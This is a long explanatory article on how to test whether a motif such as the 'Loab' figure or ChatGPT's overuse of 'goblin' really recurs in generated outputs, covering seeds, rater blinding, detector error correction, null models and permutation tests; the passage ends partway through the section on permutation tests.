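# Testing whether a motif really recurs in AI-generated images and text: seeds, null models and reporting

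## What is being claimed when a figure keeps appearing in generated outputs?

Generative models are programs that produce new images or text after training on very large collections of existing ones. People who use them often report that a motif keeps appearing although nobody asked for it. A motif is a figure, theme, symbol or word that a person can judge present or absent in one output by a written rule. The best-known motif in generated images is Loab, a woman with long dark hair, sunken eyes and red triangles on her cheeks. The artist Steph Maj Swanson, who works as Supercomposite, introduced her on Twitter in September 2022, and the images went viral within days.

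### What Swanson reported

Swanson said that she found Loab in April 2022 while experimenting with negative prompt weights. A prompt is the text a user types to describe the wanted picture, and a negative weight makes the program steer away from that description. According to Lucia (2022), in *Encyclopaedia Of The Impossible*, Swanson first typed "Brando::-1", for the opposite of the actor Marlon Brando, and got what looked like a company logo, with a city skyline and the letters "DIGITA PNTICS". She wondered whether the opposite of the logo would bring Brando back, so she typed "DIGITA PNTICS skyline logo::-1", but got a desolate-looking older woman instead.

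Waite (2022), in *Loab*, counts four pictures of the woman from this step, set against different backgrounds. One resembled an album cover, and its garbled lettering included the word that became her name. According to ScienceAlert, the lettering appeared only when Swanson ran the prompt again and the same woman came back. This discrepancy is small, but it matters because a second run that returned the same woman would be a first, informal repetition of the finding.

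Most of the images that made Loab famous came later and were made differently. Swanson fed a picture of Loab back into the program with a friend's picture of a glass tunnel surrounded by angels, and typed no text. The results were gruesome. She then combined Loab with other pictures, and combined the resulting images with one another. VICE's *Why Does This Horrifying Woman Keep Appearing in AI-Generated Images* quotes her as writing that "Almost all descendent images contain a recognizable Loab." Sometimes the woman disappeared from a line of images and reappeared later in it. Swanson estimated that she ended up with at least a thousand pictures that had some trace of Loab.

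Swanson did not name the program. She told VICE that she could neither confirm nor deny which model it was, but that Loab existed in several. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Who Is the Woman Haunting A.I.-Generated Art* (2022), she withheld the name because she did not want to start a trend of people making gory pictures with the same tools. The article also cites the technology site CNET, which had noticed that the specific prompts were not public and that nobody outside knew whether Swanson had also made milder pictures with Loab's features. The two negated prompts are public, so CNET must have meant the prompts for the rest of the work. Swanson also did not report her settings, how many prompts she tried before "Brando::-1", or how many pictures did not show the woman.

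Swanson said in The Mary Sue's *Meet Supercomposite, Creator of The AI Demon Loab* that she had not touched up the images in the main part of the story. Her statement addresses retouching but not selection, since a person can choose forty untouched pictures out of a thousand. In *The Ghost in the Machine*, the folklorist John Priegnitz finds the usual marks of a contemporary legend in the story, including vague origins and second-hand accounts, and leaves open whether it is a hoax. Nothing published shows that Swanson invented it, but a true account and an embellished one would look much the same to an outsider.

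### How a model turns random numbers into a picture or a sentence

What Swanson would have had to record depends on where the variety in generated pictures comes from. Most image generators of her time were diffusion models. Their developers add random noise to real pictures and adjust a neural network until it predicts the added noise well. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise, in the form of a grid of random numbers. The network, which also receives the prompt, estimates the noise in the grid. The program subtracts a little of that estimate and repeats the cycle, usually a few dozen times, until a picture remains. Many systems do this on a reduced grid and enlarge the result at the end. In the code published in *Implementing Negative Prompting for Stable Diffusion* (Bakshi, 2024), the grid has one eighth of the picture's height and width.

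A seed is the number that fixes the random starting noise or random draws behind one output. Running the same prompt with the same seed, settings and software produces the same picture again, while changing only the seed produces a different one. *The Determinism of Randomness* (2025) reports that some changes to the starting noise completely alter the picture's content or ruin it, while many others have hardly any visible effect. One picture from one seed is therefore weak evidence of what a prompt usually produces.

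The guidance scale sets how hard the program pushes the picture toward the prompt. Bakshi's code does this in one line. At each step the network makes two noise estimates, one with an empty prompt (*u*) and one with the user's text (*t*), and the program combines them with the guidance scale *g*:

*prediction = u + g × (t − u)*

Suppose that at one point of the grid the model predicts 2 with an empty prompt and 5 with the text. With a guidance scale of 1, the prediction is 5. With a scale of 7, it is 2 + 7 × 3 = 23, so the difference made by the text grows from 3 to 21.

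Negative prompting uses the same line, with the estimate for the unwanted text (*n*) in place of *u*. If a user supplies only unwanted text, the empty prompt takes the place of *t*. The estimates of 5 for "Brando" and 2 for no text give 5 + 7 × (2 − 5) = −16. The program moves strongly away from Brando, but the prompt doesn't specify what to move toward, so the result depends on the starting noise and on what the network learned in training. Swanson's undisclosed program may have computed its negative weights differently, but in any such scheme a negative prompt alone doesn't specify what should appear.

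It is also unsurprising that asking for the opposite of Marlon Brando's opposite did not produce Marlon Brando. *Improving image synthesis with diffusion-negative sampling* (2024) describes a way to generate a model's own "negative" of a prompt and finds that the resulting picture usually does not match what people would call the negation. Negative prompts also work inconsistently across seeds. When the researchers prompted for an airplane standing on a runway and entered "flying" as the unwanted word, it helped with some seeds and failed with others, though nothing else had changed.

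Language models have a different source of randomness. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, which may be part of a word), and the program draws one at random, adds it to the text and repeats. The temperature setting sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. If three candidates have probabilities of 70, 25 and 5 percent at a temperature of 1, the rarest falls to about half a percent at 0.5 and rises to about 14 percent at 2. A count of how often an odd word appears in a chatbot's prose will therefore vary with temperature, even if the model stays the same.

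The model version belongs on the same list. The blog minimaxir (2022) reports that within a day of Stability AI releasing Stable Diffusion 2.0, users found that identical prompts and settings gave worse pictures than in version 1.5, and that the names of some living artists no longer had any effect. The blog attributes this to a new text encoder, the component that converts the prompt into numbers. A claim about "Stable Diffusion" without a version number is therefore ambiguous, because the name covers several different programs.

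All of this fits on one line. *Project 7*, a course post at UC Santa Barbara, lists the prompt, negative prompt, 45 steps, guidance scale of 30, seed 200, image size and exact model file for a picture of a lighthouse, so anyone with that file could try to reproduce it. For the first four pictures of Loab, the public has only the prompt.

### Attempts to find her again

In a discussion titled *DIGITA PNTICS skyline logo :: -1* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, one user tried Swanson's second prompt in an online demonstration of Stable Diffusion and did not get Loab. The user also noticed that the demonstration ignored the "::-1" and drew the logo. Because the program never carried out the negation, the attempt did not test the claim. Another participant pointed out that the notation belongs to Midjourney, a commercial image generator, and inferred that Swanson had used it. That is a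 reasonable guess, but Swanson has not confirmed it.

A second discussion on the same site, SVSUKE's *"LOAB :: -1" in the flesh*, has a different flaw. The prompt in its title negates the name "Loab", but Swanson took that name from a finished picture, and it was not in the prompt that produced the woman. One participant reported failing to generate her in either Midjourney or Stable Diffusion, but did not say how many pictures they made or what prompts they used. Such failures are weak evidence against recurrence. If the woman appeared in one picture out of twenty, someone who made ten would miss her about 60 percent of the time.

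Lucia reports the most informative attempt second-hand. A Twitter user, J. C. Cantwell, found that "Loaboid traits" emerged in Midjourney from prompts such as "face::5 human::-2 person::-2", which strongly request a face and push away from humans and persons. If that is right, Loab's look may follow from a whole family of prompts and have little to do with skylines or logos. But Cantwell published no counts, the prompt requests a face outright, and far more images would qualify as a face with some Loab-like traits than as the same woman. *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a small experiment with purely negative prompting in Stable Diffusion 1.5, in which seven of ten pictures contained a detectable face. A face after a negated prompt may therefore be quite ordinary, though the same face appearing repeatedly would not be.

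### Why pictures made from Loab are not new sightings

Nearly all of the thousand images derive from a picture of Loab that Swanson used as an image prompt. In *A terrifying AI-generated woman is lurking in the abyss of latent space* (2022), she explains that some programs turn a picture into a direction on a map, just as they do with text. The map is the latent space, the model's internal arrangement of numbers in which similar content lies close together. An image prompt of Loab includes her hair, cheeks and expression, so a program that reproduces them is following the prompt. Their recurrence is no more surprising than lighthouses appearing in response to the prompt "lighthouse".

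A picture made by combining two descendants of Loab also carries information from her, even if no viewer recognizes her in the parents. Her return "out of nowhere" is much like a family trait that skips a generation. In his newsletter, Max Read called it hardly surprising that parts of a creepy-looking woman persist when someone keeps asking a program to combine her with other things. He also noted that many figures in the thread did not look especially like Loab, and that the pictures he reproduced had been chosen for their likeness to her.

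Swanson told Waite that variations on a celebrity's photograph often come out distorted, while Loab came back perfectly most of the time. This is a claim about how faithfully a model preserves one face compared with others. An easy test would be to feed in Loab and a hundred other portraits of women under the same settings, and have people who do not know the purpose judge the likenesses. The gore could be tested similarly. If combining Loab with a glass tunnel produces blood far more often than combining other sad-looking women with the same tunnel, the model has tied her features to violence. Swanson may be right on both points, but neither result would show how often Loab appears when nobody has included her in the input.

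### Four meanings of "keeps appearing"

Even with image prompts set aside, "keeps appearing" can refer to different claims, depending on what changes from one output to the next. Each claim can be written as a probability if the prompts, seeds and models are stated.

| Claim | The probability in question | What it would mean for Loab |
|---|---|---|
| The motif is frequent for one prompt | The chance that an output contains the motif when prompt, settings and model stay the same and only the seed is random | "DIGITA PNTICS skyline logo::-1", word for word, in one version of one model |
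| It survives rewording | The same chance when the prompt is also a random pick from a list of rewordings | Fifty differently worded negations of a skyline logo, in the same model |
| It appears for unrelated prompts | The same chance when the prompt is a random pick from a broad list of subjects | A thousand negated nouns from a dictionary, in the same model |
| It appears across versions or models | The same chance, computed separately for each model on a named list | The negated logo in ten models that accept negative weights |

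These probabilities can differ widely. Suppose the exact logo prompt yields the woman 40 percent of the time and no other prompt ever does. Across a list of a thousand unrelated prompts that includes it, her rate is 0.04 percent. Two people who disagree about whether "she keeps appearing" may therefore both have counted correctly, one from repeated runs of the logo prompt and the other from the whole list.

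Swanson's first four pictures concern only the claim about one prompt. She offers no evidence about rewordings, and an impressive pattern can disappear when the prompt is reworded, as critics argued about the supposed "secret language" of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. The claim about unrelated prompts is the most interesting for Loab, because there is an argument that it should be true. The computer scientist Matthew Skala, whose explanation Read summarizes, pointed out that in a space of this kind many different starting points share the same few farthest points. If a negative weight sends the program to the farthest point, then the negations of many unrelated prompts should lead to the same few pictures, and one of those might be Loab. An endpoint has to look like something, but Skala cautioned that the geometry does not explain why it should be this woman or why she should be so unpleasant.

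His argument also depends on whether negative weights seek a farthest point. In the one-line scheme above, they push the output away from a text at every step, and different random starts can finish in different places. The thousand negated nouns would help to settle this. If Skala's account is right, the same few figures should keep returning whatever the noun. If Loab belongs to the logo prompt alone, the other nouns should produce her no more often than ordinary prompts do. No published count of this kind seems to exist.

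Swanson's words to VICE set a low standard for recurrence across models, since one picture from each of two models would be enough for Loab to "exist" in both. In the abstract of her later talk, *What I Learned from Loab* (Swanson, 2023), she says that Loab arises in "certain" image models but does not list them. Cantwell found that the oldest version of Midjourney gave horrific pictures when he combined Loab with other images, while the current one gave harmless pictures, often of women facing away. He used image prompts, so his comparison concerns what each version did with her picture. The rate for each model also needs to be reported separately. A motif that appears in 60 percent of one model's outputs and never in those of five others has an average rate of 10 percent, which describes none of the six. The same care is necessary with text, for example with the goblins that users noticed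 in ChatGPT's prose.

### What a test can say about such a probability

Nobody can run a prompt with every possible seed, so a tester has to use a sample to estimate how often the figure appears. Statisticians start from a null hypothesis, the assumption that the claimed effect does not exist. For Loab, the null hypothesis might be that her prompt produces a woman like her no more often than comparable prompts do.

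Suppose that comparable prompts produce the figure in 10 percent of outputs, and that a tester runs the suspect prompt with 20 new seeds and finds it in six. Two would be typical, but six could still be luck. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Here the null hypothesis is that the suspect prompt's real rate is also 10 percent, which gives about a 1 percent chance of six or more. A small p-value means that the data fit poorly with the null hypothesis. It is often misread as the probability that the null hypothesis is true, but it cannot measure that because the calculation assumes the null hypothesis is true.

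The p-value also depends on which outputs are used for comparison. If women of this kind appear in 25 percent of comparable outputs, six or more out of 20 would happen by chance about 38 percent of the time, and the same pictures would not be evidence of anything unusual.

A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are compatible with the count. For six out of 20, a cautious standard method gives a 95 percent interval from about 12 to 54 percent. The 95 percent describes the method, meaning that if many testers each drew their own sample and computed an interval this way, at least 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true rate. The interval's width is also useful because it shows how imprecise an estimate from 20 pictures is. The woman might appear in one output out of eight or in more than half.

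Waite reports a count of four out of four for the negated logo, which would give an interval from about 40 to 100 percent. If Swanson had named the woman in advance and then drawn four new seeds, this result would have been good evidence that the prompt often produces her. But she had no woman in mind until she saw those four pictures, so a fair count would have started with the fifth.

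## What counts as the motif, and who decides that it is there?

The count of four Loabs out of four assumes that all four pictures show the same woman. Read doubted many of the likenesses in Swanson's thread, so two people could report very different counts from the same pictures. A tester therefore needs a written rule for what counts as the motif, and a way of applying it that does not depend on whether the person judging hopes to find her.

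### Writing the rule

A usable rule lists the features an output must have, settles the borderline cases and names the unit of count. For Loab, the features might be long dark hair, sunken eyes, red marks on the cheeks and an apparent age over fifty. The tester then has to decide how many of the four a picture needs. Suppose that among unrelated pictures of women, 30 percent show long dark hair, 10 percent sunken eyes, 5 percent red cheeks and 20 percent a woman over fifty, and that these features occur independently. The chance of all four together is 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.03 percent. It rises steeply as the rule gets looser:

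| Features required | Expected hits in 10,000 unrelated pictures |
|---|---|
| All four | 3 |
| At least three | 106 |
| At least two | 1,179 |

The same pictures contain almost 400 times as many Loabs under the loosest rule as under the strictest. A loose rule is legitimate if the tester chooses it before looking at the outputs and applies it equally to the comparison pictures.

Borderline cases are easiest to settle with examples from a small pilot set that is excluded from the final count. For example, the tester may have to decide whether to count a woman in profile with only one cheek visible, or a red glow from a lamp. The tester writes down each decision and keeps the picture with it.

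Themes are harder to define than figures. "A line that winds at least one and a half times around a center while moving away from it" would exclude concentric circles, but the tester would still have to decide about snail shells, staircases and curls of hair. *GEB-Bench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) defined 25 abstract patterns, including the spiral, and generated pictures and stories to express them. Its rule for a spiral story calls for sections of 6, 12, 24 and 48 words, which a program can count. The pictures were more ambiguous. The researchers had a recent model, GPT-6 Astra, review 210 of them without the intended labels and allowed it to accept several patterns for each. It chose the intended pattern alone for 39.0 percent of the pictures and accepted more than one for 45.2 percent. A picture of a camera, for instance, fitted self-reference, recursion and nesting. If pictures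 made to express one pattern are this ambiguous, a person looking for spirals in unrelated pictures will find many that someone else would describe differently.

The unit of count matters most for text. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the share of responses that contain a pattern from the number of occurrences per thousand words. It also recommends reporting response length, since any pattern is more likely to appear in a longer answer.

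The choice of what to count can change a result considerably. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that a "Nerdy" personality that users could select accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin". If Nerdy answers containing the word typically used it twice and other such answers used it once, Nerdy would account for only half of the answers containing it. That is still far above its 2.5 percent share of all responses. Similarly, when an image generator returns four pictures per request, a tester can count pictures or requests.

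### Raters who do not know what to look for

People tend to see what they expect. *Experimental Design and Data Analysis Issues Contribute to Inconsistent Results* gives an example from research on the nerve disease ALS. An assessor found statistically significant differences between groups when they knew which group was experimental but not when they worked blind, although the raw measurements were not dramatically different.

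Holman, Head and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences*, compared 83 pairs of similar blind and non-blind studies in evolutionary biology. The non-blind study reported the larger effect in 53 pairs, and lack of blinding was associated with effects about 27 percent larger on average. The researchers caution that blind and non-blind studies may also differ in other ways. For medical trials, *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* finds that unblinded assessors exaggerated subjective outcomes, while the average bias was negligible in analyses that pooled subjective and objective outcomes. Blinding should therefore matter much more when judging whether an image looks like Loab than when checking whether an answer contains the word "goblin".

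To blind the raters, a tester mixes pictures from the suspect prompt with pictures from control prompts, which are similar in length, kind and style but should not evoke the motif. The tester then shuffles the pictures and removes file names and prompts. The raters should not know the claim, and ideally should never have heard of Loab. Asking about several features, such as hats, windows and red cheeks, helps keep the important question from standing out. The tester can also include a few pictures that certainly show the motif, to check whether the raters recognize it, and leave these out of the final count. Text is harder to blind because an answer often reveals the question, but raters can judge a short passage without knowing which model produced it.

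The human check in *GEB-Bench* fell short of this standard. Reviewers could see the models' predictions while they worked, and each item had only one completed review, so there was no way to measure agreement between reviewers.

With two raters, the simplest measure is the share of pictures on which they agree, but this is misleading for a rare motif. Suppose they judge 100 pictures. Both see the woman in 6 and neither sees her in 86, while each sees her in 4 where the other does not. They agree on 92 percent. But each rater answered "yes" 10 times, and two people who picked 10 pictures at random would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82 percent. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the raters achieved:

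*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

Here kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On a widely used scale by Landis and Koch, values above 0.8 are "almost perfect" and values between 0.41 and 0.60 are "moderate", although the boundaries are arbitrary. For more than two raters, or when some judgments are missing, researchers often use a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), raters agreed 98.3 percent of the time, and alpha was 0.86.

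Raters agree less when criteria are vague. In *Believing without Seeing* (2025), two experts judged vision-language models' explanations of their answers about pictures. Their kappa was 0.68 for whether an explanation was faithful to the picture, but only 0.46 for a less concrete quality, its "contrastiveness". If kappa is low, the tester should revise the rule and start again with new pictures. Raters can settle the remaining disagreements by discussion, as two annotators did for 15 of 120 samples in *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026), but the tester should report the kappa from before the discussion. A high kappa does not show that the raters are right, since they can share a misunderstanding.

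### Letting a program do the counting

Paying human raters becomes expensive when a test needs thousands of outputs. For text, the cheapest alternative is a keyword search. It finds a word almost without error, but a given use may not be an instance of the motif. When OpenAI looked for other creatures that its models overused, it identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend two counts, one of responses that contain the pattern and one of responses in which a human annotator finds it unwarranted. The search rule should also cover plurals, spelling variants and repeated hits.

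A program can compare pictures by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar pictures usually get similar lists. Researchers have used the similarity between embeddings to group default images, the pictures a model produces for many unrelated prompts it does not understand. To test for Loab, the tester measures how similar each output is to a reference picture of her and counts it as a hit above some threshold, such as 0.8 on a scale where 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction. A high threshold misses some pictures of Loab and a low one counts other women as her, so the tester should choose the threshold using hand-labeled pictures and then keep it fixed. The score also reflects lighting, framing and style, so a different woman in the same gloomy light may score higher than Loab on a beach.

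Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, tested how such programs respond to objects that only look like faces. They used 400 photographed details, such as wood grain or electrical outlets, in which people saw a non-human face. One version of CLIP, a widely used model that embeds pictures and captions together, matched 18.8 percent of them to the caption "a human face". When the researchers cut the same details into tiles and shuffled them, which destroyed the face, the model matched 86.0 percent to that caption.

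The most flexible option is a vision-language model, which takes a picture and a question and answers in words. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) uses one to measure unrequested visual habits by asking it four yes/no questions about every picture. Such a model can apply a written rule to thousands of outputs, but the wording of the question can change the result. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the model LLaVA-1.5 labeled 11 percent of the face-like details "human" when the prompt listed only the category names, 59 percent when it defined the category as "a human face", and 96 percent when it mentioned that the picture might contain a face-like pattern. Another model, Qwen2-VL, labeled every patch of plain color "human" under the second wording. Asked to describe 20 such patches, it described a person each time.

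These are small, older models, and newer ones do better. In *GEB-Bench*, Gemini 3.8 Flash identified 86.2 percent of the scenes when choosing from 25 patterns. In a separate test in the same paper, its accuracy fell from 100 percent on bare diagrams to 76.0 percent on cluttered, photorealistic pictures, which are closer to what people post online. *GenOlympiad* (2026) reports that its automatic evaluation agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 95.3 percent of 365 questions about generated pictures. But on 117 questions whose answers needed grounding in visual evidence, agreement was only 68.4 percent when the researchers skipped the grounding step and asked the model directly.

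In *NegT2IBench* (2026), annotators labeling 600 generated images agreed with one another at a kappa of only about 0.66, so no judge could have matched all of them. The study also found that a judge's verdicts depend on whether the question is phrased positively or as a negation. *GenPuzzle* (2026) concludes that a model can support overall scores but that ambiguous pictures still need human review. That is a serious limitation for claims like the one about Loab, where ambiguous pictures may make up much of the count.

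A judge can also be good at catching one kind of error and miss most cases of another, which a single accuracy figure would not show. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026), a GPT-4o judge checked descriptions of scientific figures. It flagged omissions too often and caught only 7 percent of the invented content that human annotators had marked.

Errors of this kind can change a study's conclusion. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 text-labeling tasks from social science with 18 language models and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the results. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31 percent of the hypotheses. By choosing among models and a few paraphrases of the instructions, the researchers could produce a false positive for 94.4 percent of the hypotheses that had no real effect. The tester should therefore fix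 the rule for the motif, the judge, its version and the exact question in advance.

### Correcting for an imperfect detector

Two numbers describe a detector's errors, whether the detector is a keyword search, a threshold or a model. Sensitivity is the share of outputs with the motif that it flags, and specificity is the share of outputs without the motif that it correctly leaves alone. Flagged outputs come from two sources. Some contain the motif and the detector caught it, and others do not contain it and are false alarms:

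*observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)*

Solving this equation for the true rate gives

*true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that judge answers. Suppose a detector with 90 percent sensitivity and 98 percent specificity flags 3 percent of 10,000 pictures. The true rate is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1), or about 1.1 percent. About 114 pictures show the woman, and the detector flags 102 of them, but it also flags 198 of the other 9,886. Two thirds of the 300 flagged pictures are therefore false positives, although the detector classifies about 98 percent of all the pictures correctly.

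Lee and colleagues show that an uncorrected count overstates rare outcomes and understates common ones. For this detector, the error changes direction at a true rate of about 17 percent. False alarms can also hide a real difference. If the woman appears in 4 percent of outputs from the suspect prompt and 1 percent from the control prompts, the detector will flag about 5.5 and 2.9 percent, and a fourfold difference will look less than twofold.

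The correction is only as accurate as the estimates it uses. If the 98 percent specificity came from 100 hand-labeled pictures without the motif, two of which the detector wrongly flagged, the 95 percent interval for the false-alarm rate would run from about 0.2 to 7 percent. At the lower end, the corrected rate would be about 3 percent. Any false-alarm rate above 3 percent would make the corrected rate negative, so false alarms alone could explain all the hits. For a rare motif, nearly all the hand-labeling should therefore go into pictures without it.

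*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for rare events, warns that even a corrected count becomes meaningless when only about one case in a thousand is positive. The study instead applied the correction to a smaller set of reports selected by a first search, about 78 percent of which were true cases. A tester looking for Loab can similarly have people check all 300 flagged pictures to remove false alarms, and a random sample of the unflagged ones to roughly estimate how many the detector missed.

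The error rates must also hold for the pictures the tester applies them to. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction on 65,704 pairs of review comments and acknowledged an untested assumption, that a judge checked on pairs involving AI reviewers makes errors at the same rate on pairs from human reviewers. A similar assumption could easily fail for Loab. If a negated prompt produces gloomier pictures than the control prompts do, and the detector mistakes gloomy women for Loab, the negated prompt will get more hits even if she never appears. The tester should measure the error rates separately for the negated-prompt pictures and the control pictures.

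A count of zero needs the same caution. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that reported no defects in one test set, and argues that such a result cannot set an upper limit on the true defect rate unless people have independently labeled some of the cases.

### Combining a small human sample with a large machine count

If people have labeled a random sample of the outputs, the tester can also correct the machine's count without estimating sensitivity and specificity. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a general method for this. In its simplest form, the tester takes the machine's rate for the large set and adds the average difference between the human and machine labels (human minus machine) in the sample.

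Suppose the machine flags 3.0 percent of 10,000 pictures. In a random sample of 500 others from the same prompts, it flags 16 (3.2 percent), while people find the woman in 7 (1.4 percent), 6 of which the machine also flagged. The machine's rate was 1.8 percentage points too high in the sample, so the corrected rate for the large set is 3.0 − 1.8, or 1.2 percent, with a margin of error of about 1.3 points either way. The 500 human labels alone give a more precise estimate, 1.4 percent with a margin of about 1.0 point. The corrected estimate is less precise because it relies fully on a machine that makes many false alarms.

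A later refinement, which *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes, gives the machine a weight:

*estimate = human rate in sample + weight × (machine rate in large set − machine rate in sample)*

A weight of 1 gives the simple version, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. The estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, and a well-chosen weight makes it at least as precise as the human labels alone. In the example, the best weight is about 0.36, which gives an estimate of 1.3 percent with a margin of about 0.9 percentage points. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the correlation between human and machine labels. Here, the machine's 10,000 labels reduce the number of human labels needed by about 30 percent.

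The two corrections fail in different circumstances. Prediction-powered inference needs a human-labeled sample that resembles the large set, and Lee and colleagues show that it can be biased otherwise. The older formula still works when the sample has a different share of Loabs, provided that the detector's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. For a test with a few hundred outputs, it may not be worth using either correction. Baumann and colleagues found that using only 100 human labels kept false positives to around 10 percent, compared with 30 to 40 percent for methods that mixed human and machine labels without correction.

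## More often than what: how is a null model chosen?

Six Loabs in 20 pictures can be surprising or ordinary, depending on which outputs the tester compares them with. That choice is part of the null model, a stated description of how the outputs would look if the claimed effect did not exist. The tester uses it to compute how often each count would occur by chance. Testers can choose from at least six comparisons, and a positive result means something different under each.

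| Comparison | What an excess of Loabs would show |
|---|---|
| Matched control prompts | This prompt produces her more often than similar prompts do |
| Empty or nonsense prompts | She appears more often than when the model has no usable instructions |
| Training data or human work | The model produces her more often than people do |
| Another model, same prompts | This model produces her more often than the other one does |
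| Matched control motifs | She is more frequent than other, equally specific figures |
| Shuffled prompt labels | How often she appears depends on the prompt |

### Where each comparison misleads

Matched control prompts are usually the best choice, but the tester has to decide what to match. If the control for "DIGITA PNTICS skyline logo::-1" is "a bowl of fruit", an excess of women shows only that pictures of fruit rarely contain people. If the claim is about this particular logo, other negated logos make a better control. If the claim is that negation produces Loab, the control should be the same words without the minus sign. A control can also be too similar to the original prompt. If it negates almost the same logo, it may produce Loab for the same reason, and the excess will disappear even though the effect is real.

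Nonsense prompts are not a neutral baseline, even though they request nothing in particular. Midjourney always returns a picture, even for unfamiliar words, and *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues, 2025) shows that the result is often a default image that it also produces for unrelated words. For example, the researchers describe a typical result for "pagpag", a Tagalog word for a dish made from scavenged leftovers, as a painting of a woman with a cloud covering her face. They first identified ten default images by hand. Then they grouped more than 750,000 Midjourney images by visual similarity, looked for groups whose prompts had little in common, and found default images among pictures that ordinary users had requested.

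A nonsense baseline can therefore hide a real excess or create a false one. Suppose that a gaunt woman is one of the default images and appears in 30 percent of nonsense outputs but only 2 percent of ordinary ones. A suspect prompt that produces her 30 percent of the time will then show no excess. If the default images are all landscapes, even a prompt that produces women at an everyday rate will seem to produce too many. Nonsense prompts would still help to show whether Loab is a default image, because "DIGITA PNTICS" is not a phrase that any model is likely to know and can be compared with other invented names. In the scheme for negative prompts described earlier, an empty prompt shows what the program draws when nothing pushes it away from a logo.

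A comparison with the training data seems more direct, since a model that learned from pictures might be expected to reproduce their proportions. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, made this comparison for 62 occupations, using an early version of Stable Diffusion. They compared how far the training pictures and the generated pictures were from an even split between men and women. Women appeared in 25 percent of the training pictures whose captions mentioned an engineer and in 10 percent of the generated pictures of engineers. The distance from 50 percent grew from 25 to 40 points, so the model seemed to amplify the imbalance by 15 points. The average over all occupations was 12.57 points.

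But the captions and the prompts differed. People who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. About 68 percent of the captions for female mechanics mentioned it, compared with 30 percent for male mechanics, while the researchers' prompts never did. Among engineer pictures whose captions did not mention gender, only 10 percent showed women, the same share as in the generated set. When the researchers kept only captions that left out gender and were worded much like the prompts, the average amplification fell from 12.57 to 4.35 points, so about two thirds of the apparent effect had come from comparing mismatched captions and prompts.

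The same problem arises with text. Goblins are rare in newspapers and common in fantasy games, so a chatbot that people use for role-playing will mention them more often than a newspaper does, even if it has no unusual tendency to use the word. A fairer baseline is what people write in reply to the same requests. The training data for most commercial models is not public, so a tester can only guess at its proportions.

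Giving the same prompts to another model removes this difficulty, because any goblins that result from the prompts should appear in both models' outputs. However, two models trained on similar collections can both overproduce the same motif, and then neither will show an excess over the other. The second model must also carry out the same instruction. The online demonstration drew the logo despite Swanson's minus sign, so it could not have served as a baseline for a negated prompt.

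A tester can keep the prompt and model fixed and change the motif. For goblins, this means listing perhaps 50 other creatures that people mention about as often as goblins and seeing where goblins rank. For Loab, it means inventing equally specific women, such as one over fifty with short gray hair, wide-set eyes and blue dots on her chin. If the invented women turn up as often as Loab, the rule for recognizing her is probably too loose. However, the same cause may affect both the motif and its controls. Goblins would look less unusual on a list with trolls and ogres, which OpenAI's models also overused. Choosing the motif after seeing the ranking is also misleading, because one of the 51 creatures has to come first even if the model has no preferences.

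The last option uses no new outputs. The tester pools pictures from many prompts and shuffles the prompt labels. If Loab appears mostly under certain prompts, shuffling will usually spread her more evenly across them. This tests whether her frequency depends on the prompt, so it will miss a figure that appears equally often under every prompt. If a woman appears in 60 percent of the pictures for every prompt, the shuffled records will look like the real one.

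### A p-value from shuffling

Shuffling also gives a p-value without requiring a known rate for the controls. Suppose that Swanson had named Loab in advance, that four new pictures from her prompt all showed the woman, and that none of four pictures from a control prompt did. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight pictures "suspect" and the other four "control". If the two prompts produce the woman equally often, all 70 are equally likely, and only one gives all four Loabs to the suspect prompt. The p-value is therefore 1/70, or about 1.4 percent.

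The argument requires the labels to be exchangeable, meaning that under the null hypothesis every way of assigning them to the outputs is equally likely. This assumption is reasonable for two prompts in the same model if each picture gets a fresh random seed. It fails if the tester made the suspect pictures in April and the controls in September, after an update, because the labels then also correspond to different model versions. It also fails when the pictures under one label come from a handful of prompts, since pictures from the same prompt tend to resemble one another. The tester then has to shuffle the labels across whole prompts, not individual pictures.

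With 20 pictures from each prompt, there are about 138 billion ways to assign the labels. A permutation test therefore tries a random selection of them and computes

*p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as extreme) / (1 + number of shuffles)*

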